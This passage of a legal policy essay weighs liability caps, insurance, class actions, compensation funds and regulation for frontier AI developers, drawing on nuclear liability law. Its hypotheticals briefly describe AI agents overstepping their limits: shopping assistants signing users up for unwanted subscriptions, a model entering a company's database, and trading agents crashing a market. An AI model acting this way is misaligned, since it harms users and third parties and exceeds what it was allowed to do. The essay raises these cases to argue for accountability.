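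### Where AI differs from nuclear power

A reactor has one licensed operator, which controls the plant every day and cannot give away copies of it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is in a similar position. But one that publishes a model's weights is more like the reactor's supplier, which nuclear law protects from liability. The operators are then the thousands of people who run copies of the model, most of whom have no insurance or licence.

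Channelling all liability to the developer would give victims someone to sue. But a company that carelessly removed the model's safeguards would escape liability. The law could let the developer recover money from anyone who altered a model recklessly or deliberately. India's experience with suppliers suggests that this would discourage some firms from modifying models, which may be acceptable if those firms are mainly the reckless ones.

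The American industry layer works partly because 95 reactors share the cost. If five frontier developers shared $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, which the richest could easily afford. If they shared $150 billion, each would owe $30 billion. The proposal for sharing excess damages that Oxford Law Blogs described would create such a layer for AI. It would improve on Price-Anderson's equal shares by charging riskier developers more, but each developer would still rely on a handful of rivals.

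AI insurers also have far less experience, although this difference is easy to exaggerate. Nuclear insurers started in 1957 with almost no accidents to learn from, and they still have few large ones. They relied on engineers who inspected plants and worked out how each might fail. Trout cites a 1981 analysis of their premiums, which implied that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while an official study had estimated once in 20,000. By 1992 the accident record showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

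This is encouraging for AI insurance, but the engineers studied slowly changing machines whose physics they understood. A developer may replace its best model within months, and nobody can inspect the weights and list the ways it might fail. This makes cover more expensive. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At that rate, $500 million of cover would cost an AI developer $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for a nuclear site.

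### Choosing between a cap and unlimited liability

A low cap would badly weaken deterrence. Without a cap, the developer with $200 billion would spend $2 billion on safety to avoid a $200 billion accident. With liability capped at the American nuclear figure of $16.3 billion, it would expect to pay about $490 million if it spent nothing on safety and about $1.24 billion in total if it spent $1 billion, so it would spend nothing. It would keep spending $2 billion only if it stood to lose at least about $143 billion, the same threshold that applies when a developer's assets are limited.

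A high cap would do much less damage. A developer with $50 billion doesn't care whether its liability is capped at $143 billion or unlimited, because it would be bankrupt in either case. Compulsory insurance for the full $143 billion, if insurers priced it well, would still make the developer spend $2 billion on safety. This is the best version of Trout's argument, but it requires about 70 times the minimum cover he suggests.

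The government can also punish carelessness separately from liability. It covers the full liability of the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, but the department can fine them for safety violations, and employees who knowingly break the rules can face criminal charges. A law that caps AI developers' liability should include similar penalties, and insurance should not cover them.

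Families near Three Mile Island got cash within days because insurers already had the money and staff to pay them. Unlimited liability with compulsory insurance could deliver payment just as quickly, so the nuclear record doesn't show that caps speed it up. In a very large accident, a cap may slow payment down, because someone has to decide how to divide a limited fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal court must then approve a plan for dividing the money before victims can receive more than 15 per cent of it.

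Insurers do not need a legal cap on liability to limit their own losses, because every policy has a limit. TEPCO had cover even though Japan has unlimited liability for nuclear operators. A cap becomes necessary only if the law requires a developer to insure everything it might owe, because no insurer could promise unlimited cover. A legislature could instead require cover up to a fixed amount and leave the developer liable for the rest. Channelling liability to one party helps insurers more than a cap does, because they can commit all their money to a single policy.

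The best argument for a cap is that it makes strict liability politically easier to enact and keep. Congress has extended Price-Anderson five times, most recently until 2065, and the amount available has grown from $560 million to $16.3 billion. Reactor owners accepted no-fault liability and a duty to pay for each other's accidents in return for a limit. AI developers might accept a similar bargain, but would probably fight an unlimited rule for years or persuade a later legislature to repeal it.

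An industry that gets a cap has an incentive to keep it low. American law adjusts the retrospective premiums for inflation every five years, while India kept the same overall ceiling for 15 years. Adjusting an AI cap only for inflation could leave it too low, because the damage a model can do may grow much faster than prices. A legislature that offers developers a cap should therefore let it expire after two or three years, so that developers have to justify it again for the models they are building by then.

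## Harms that lawsuits do not reach, and the case for regulation beforehand

A liability cap or an insurance policy matters only once somebody makes a claim, and some of the harm that AI can do would never lead to one. Under absolute liability, victims do not have to prove fault, but other obstacles often stop them from suing.

| Kind of harm | Example | Does absolute liability help? |
|---|---|---|
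| Too small per person | Shopping assistants sign millions of people up for a $40 service | No, because nobody sues |
| Purely economic | A model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, and the company pays for an investigation | Only if the law covers financial loss |
| No identifiable victim | Fake reports of fraud make voters distrust an honest election | No |
| Slow to appear | Bad dosage advice damages people's kidneys over 15 years | Partly, if the deadline for suing is long enough |
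| Caused by many models | Trading agents from ten developers all sell at once and crash a market | Rarely, because no single model made the difference |
| Abroad | A chatbot built on an American model gives patients in Southeast Asia wrong advice | Only if a court can make the developer pay |
| Too large for the courts | A pandemic kills so many people that the legal system stops working | No |

The database example comes from Ramakrishnan, who cites a 2003 California case in which Intel sued a former employee for sending mass emails to its staff. Intel lost because the emails had not damaged its computers. If a model hacked a company without damaging anything, the company could lose its lawsuit for the same reason.

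A statute could make developers pay for financial loss, but it would need a limit. If an AI-assisted attack closes a port, shipping firms lose money, and so do factories that run out of parts and the cafés where the factory workers eat. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "indeterminate" liability unfair. A reasonable rule would cover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion and the lost income of the business whose systems the model entered, but not losses further along the chain.

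A voter cannot sue over damage to public debate, because her neighbours have all suffered the same loss. Even Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, accepts that tort law can't deal with election interference. In his example of a harm too remote for liability, Meta publishes a model's weights, and Chinese laboratories learn from them and catch up. OpenAI then hurries, takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable, so Weil suggests that governments may need to regulate open release directly.

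Harms that develop slowly may appear after the deadline for suing has passed. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, victims generally have ten years to claim for property damage, as Tran explains in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Many member countries now allow 30 years for injuries, because radiation can take that long to make people ill. An AI law could also allow 30 years, but the developer may no longer exist by then.

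When many models cause a harm together, a plaintiff may be unable to prove that any one developer caused it. Suppose trading agents from ten developers all sell and the market crashes, but sales by any seven of them would have been enough. Each developer can argue that the crash would have happened without its agent's sales. Courts make an exception when two fires merge and burn down a house, but it is unclear whether they would do the same for ten companies whose agents each did something ordinary.

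### Twenty million losses of 40 dollars

Suppose an update to a popular model causes shopping assistants to accept a subscription their users never asked for. Twenty million people lose $40 each, or $800 million in total. Nobody sues, because suing would cost each person more than $40 in time and fees.

If 20 million people each lost $60 to an unwanted subscription, the total would be $1.2 billion, but each victim would have little reason to sue. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill wouldn't help, because it requires more than $1 billion of property damage, and an unwanted subscription probably isn't property damage. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary tort law currently gives developers no duty to prevent financial loss from a model that wrongly makes or accepts a contract offer.

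Removing the need to prove fault would change very little. If one victim in 1,000 sued and won, the developer would pay $800,000 for $800 million of harm. It would save money by skipping a $5 million test, even if it knew the test would catch the flaw.

#### Class actions

A class action lets a few victims sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. If one update causes twenty million people to lose $40 each, lawyers who would never take one person's case will take the combined $800 million case for a share of the award. Identical losses from a single update are also the easiest claims for judges to decide together.

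The main drawback is that much of the money may never reach the victims. In a 2019 study of consumer settlements, the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, found that a median of 9 per cent of eligible people filed claims. If the developer settled for $400 million, lawyers and administrators took $80 million, and 9 per cent of victims claimed $40 each, the victims would receive $72 million in total and $248 million would be left over. Returning that money to the developer would reduce its cost to $152 million, so a court that cares about deterrence should send it elsewhere.

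Developers can also use a chatbot's terms of service to block class actions by its users, though those terms don't bind strangers whom the model harms. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced a term in their contract that required them to arbitrate individually.

#### Public enforcement

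An attorney general or a federal agency can sue on behalf of all 20 million people, and arbitration terms don't bind officials who never signed them. Such a suit seems the best remedy for the unwanted subscriptions, because the companies that took the payments know whom they charged, so a court could order automatic refunds.

Taxpayers pay for public enforcement, and officials must choose among many possible cases. They may also be reluctant to sue a company that their government wants to support. They can recover money only if the law gives them that power. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting money back for consumers, because the statute the agency relied on mentioned only court orders to stop illegal conduct.

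#### Levies and compensation funds

A levy charges developers before anyone is hurt, so it can pay for losses that nobody can trace to a particular model. But a flat levy charges careful and careless developers the same amount, so it gives neither a reason to improve. Weil explains that a levy that varies with risk would be hard to set. A carbon tax works because the harm from a tonne of carbon is fairly easy to estimate, but the risk added by a developer's particular decision is much harder to measure.

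A no-fault fund pays victims without a lawsuit or proof of fault. Tran's main example is the funds that international agencies set up for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines, which paid victims in places that included conflict zones and countries with weak courts. A similar fund could help people whose kidneys failed after years of bad AI advice, if it accepted weaker proof of causation than a court would.

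Such a fund would be a poor way to repay $40 losses, because checking 20 million claims at $5 each would cost $100 million. Its administrators would also have to decide who qualifies, and the money can sit unused, as India's relief fund did for years. Tran also reports the objection that vaccines protect the whole population, whereas AI developers mostly work for profit, so a taxpayer-funded scheme would make the public cover losses while the companies kept their profits. Paying for the fund through a levy on developers would avoid this problem.

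### Victims in other countries

A victim abroad has to find a court with authority over the developer, establish which country's law applies, and collect the money. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He never sued, but even this simple dispute between one man and one company raised difficult questions about jurisdiction and applicable law.

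Courts often apply the law of the place where the harm happened. An Indian court could therefore apply absolute liability to an American developer whose model injured someone in Delhi. If the victim sued in the United States instead, the judge might dismiss the case so that it could be heard in India, as happened with the Bhopal claims.

A plaintiff who won in India would still have to enforce the judgment in California if the developer kept its money there. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which their courts generally enforce foreign money judgments, but it doesn't cover fines or penalties. A developer could argue that damages scaled to its size under the Indian rule are partly a penalty, which could put ordinary compensation at risk. That is another reason to leave such scaling out of a law for AI.

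A treaty could make enforcement more reliable. A 2019 Hague convention requires its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments, but they may refuse to enforce damages that exceed the victim's actual loss. The convention also does not cover judgments from non-member countries. Weil thinks a treaty between the United States and China on enforcing tort judgments would help a great deal with AI, but he doubts it is politically feasible.

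Lawsuits are also harder when one company develops the model and another builds the product. In another of Tran's examples, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients can sue the local company, but it may have little money. The American developer has plenty of money, but the law is unsettled on whether the patients can claim from it.

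Absolute liability doesn't work against a foreign developer that has no local assets and whose home courts won't enforce the judgment. It could even make matters worse, because domestic developers would have to charge for a risk that foreign rivals could ignore. Requiring a foreign developer to post security before it sells access to its models won't stop people from downloading open weights. When a local company deploys an open-weight model, that company may be the only one a court can make pay.

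Nuclear treaties offer a more ambitious solution. They bring all claims from an accident before the courts of one country, usually the one where it happened. According to Tran, the European treaties require at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country itself and €300 million from the member states together.

These treaties took decades to develop and still have gaps. Until the late 1980s, an accident in a country that belonged to the Paris Convention didn't automatically create liability in countries that had joined the Vienna Convention. China, which has many reactors, belongs to neither. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement on AI even harder. There is also a practical obstacle, because a model that harms people in 50 countries at once has no obvious accident site.

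### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Since liability leaves these gaps, a government may want to prevent harm directly, by requiring precautions before a company acts. Shavell compared the two approaches in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He argued that the choice depends on four things:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** If companies know more than officials do, liability works better, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
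- **Ability to pay.** If a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, liability deters it too little, but a regulator can still require precautions.
- **Chance of escaping suit.** A company that victims are unlikely to sue also has too little reason to be careful.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts get involved only after harm, while regulators have to inspect every company, including those that would never have had an accident.

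In Shavell's view, knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, while the other two favour regulation. For frontier AI, the answer depends on the kind of harm:

| | One hospital's deleted records | $40 losses for 20 million people | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Liability | Liability | Unclear |
| Ability to pay | Liability | Liability | Regulation |
| Chance of escaping suit | Liability | Regulation | Regulation |
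| Administrative cost | Liability | Unclear | Regulation |

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is an argument for relying on liability. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because developers don't understand those risks well either. Governments may also know more about some of the risks, such as which hostile states are trying to steal a model. A regulator can also compare results from every developer, whereas each developer sees mainly its own.

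Ramakrishnan draws a different conclusion from the developers' superior knowledge. He thinks the most urgent task is to identify the risks, and society depends on developers to do it. Liability can discourage them from looking, which is especially harmful given that dependence.

When a developer could cause harm worth many times its assets, its inability to pay is a reason to favour regulation. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make such a company more reckless. Suppose a developer's model causes a disaster, and the developer expects to be bankrupt when the court case ends in four years. It may then race to release an even riskier model, a choice economists call gambling for resurrection. The new model might earn enough to save the company, and a second disaster would cost its owners little more because they already expect to lose everything.

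Developers also have a good chance of avoiding lawsuits over many of the harms described above. Absolute liability lowers that chance a little by making weak cases worth bringing, but it can't help a victim who doesn't know that a model was involved. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

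Regulation costs little compared with a catastrophe because there are few frontier developers to inspect. If a regulator and the paperwork it created cost $200 million a year, they would pay for themselves by cutting the yearly chance of a $200 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. Delay can cost more than inspection, which is a good reason to review only the most dangerous models. A 30-day review of a model that would earn $3 billion a year postpones about $250 million of income, along with the benefits to users.

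### Liability at the centre or in the gaps

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should play a supporting role in governing frontier AI. They would probably prefer regulation if they had to choose between the two. Liability can fill the gap until adequate regulation exists, and afterwards it can correct some of the regulator's weaknesses. Courts can judge new kinds of accidents before an agency has updated its rules, and a company will find it harder to influence judges in many states than to influence one agency.

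Besides failing to reach some harms, tort law develops slowly, because cases can take years or even decades and most settle before a judge rules. By the time a court decides what a careful developer should have done, AI models may have changed completely.

Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece. He thinks the basic problem is that developers create risks that other people bear, and liability addresses this directly by making developers pay. Regulators have to estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk, with less information than the developers have, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. He argues that developers would follow the clearly worthwhile rules anyway if they expected to pay for accidents.

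He also argues that no rules could guarantee safety, short of a global ban on models above a certain level of ability, because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. For the same reason he rejects the nuclear model, which combines strict safety rules with capped liability. That model relies on governments knowing how to make a nuclear plant safe. To deal with slow courts, he proposes that legislatures settle the liability rules in advance.

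A regulator can require developers to test for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check the results, isolate hacking tests from the internet and report escapes. Weil is right that it can't write down how to build a safe model, but these rules don't require that. His claim that developers would take such precautions anyway holds only if they expect to be sued and to be able to pay, which is least likely for the worst harms.

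The two sides are closer than they appear, because Weil's compulsory insurance would also stop some releases beforehand. He calls it "a bit of a hybrid". In practice it is a licensing system in which an insurer, rather than an official, usually decides. Weil also accepts that developers may be unable to keep out foreign governments' hackers, so some security rules and direct government help may be necessary.

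By 2026 Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article, supported regulation more firmly. He still defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits, but he calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. His proposed penalties for developers that fail to investigate would help, but he doubts they could overcome the incentives liability itself creates.

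Ramakrishnan's argument is more persuasive than Weil's when applied to catastrophes, since prevention cannot depend on a lawsuit that may never happen. But the argument doesn't show that liability should stay limited to negligence once regulation exists. A regulator that requires testing and reporting would make it harder for strictly liable developers to hide what they find.

### Whether obeying the rules should be a defence

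If a regulator approves a model and the model then hurts someone, the developer will argue that it complied with the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts normally treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. They think a legislature should be careful about making compliance a complete defence.

American law is inconsistent about whether federal approval of a medical product blocks lawsuits over it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a patient's claims over a catheter that burst during a heart procedure, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm sue over a drug's warning label, although the agency had approved that label too.

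A complete defence would discourage developers from going beyond the rules. Suppose the rules require a test for hacking ability, and while running it a developer discovers that its model gives some patients dangerous advice. A fix would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of harm. But with a complete defence, the developer wouldn't be liable for that harm, so it would save nothing by paying for the fix. Shavell likewise concluded that compliance shouldn't automatically protect a company, because some companies pose more risk than the average company for which the regulator wrote the rule.

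Under absolute liability, compliance cannot be a defence to compensation, because that would bring back the exception for activities authorised by statute. Bhagwati reasoned in the Delhi gas case that permission to run a dangerous business comes with a duty to pay for its accidents. On that reasoning, even a developer that obeyed every rule would have to pay, which may seem unfair. A fair compromise would protect compliant developers from punitive damages but still make them compensate victims. The Illinois bill is much more generous to developers, since it would protect one that was merely careless if it had published some safety documents.

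Absolute liability also removes one benefit of combining lawsuits with regulation. In a negligence case, breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of carelessness, so a developer that breaks one is more likely to have to pay. Under absolute liability, the developer owes the victim the same amount whether or not it followed the rule. The regulator would therefore need its own penalties. A legislature could adapt Ramakrishnan's suggestion to charge a developer extra when a catastrophe follows from its failure to use a specific precaution that a comparable developer already used.

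### American oversight in December 2026

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order that invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their models. The agencies cannot block a release. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

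Senators were drafting a much stronger bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If those included liability laws, no state could have adopted the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill.

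Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that, around the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner.

Also on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Under it, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

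On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim to hold the first board reviews by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

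Supporters of self-regulation see this as progress. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londono (2026) calls the voluntary approach a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves some questions open. Companies can agree on such measures within months, while the Senate could not agree on a bill. But the accord falls well short of what Ramakrishnan wants, because a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty and no official can stop it from releasing a model that its own auditor considers dangerous.

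A victim who sued for negligence could still use the accord's January standards as evidence against a company that failed to meet them. This gives the companies a reason to write standards that are easy to meet. Absolute liability would largely remove that reason, because a developer would owe the same compensation whether the standards were high or low.
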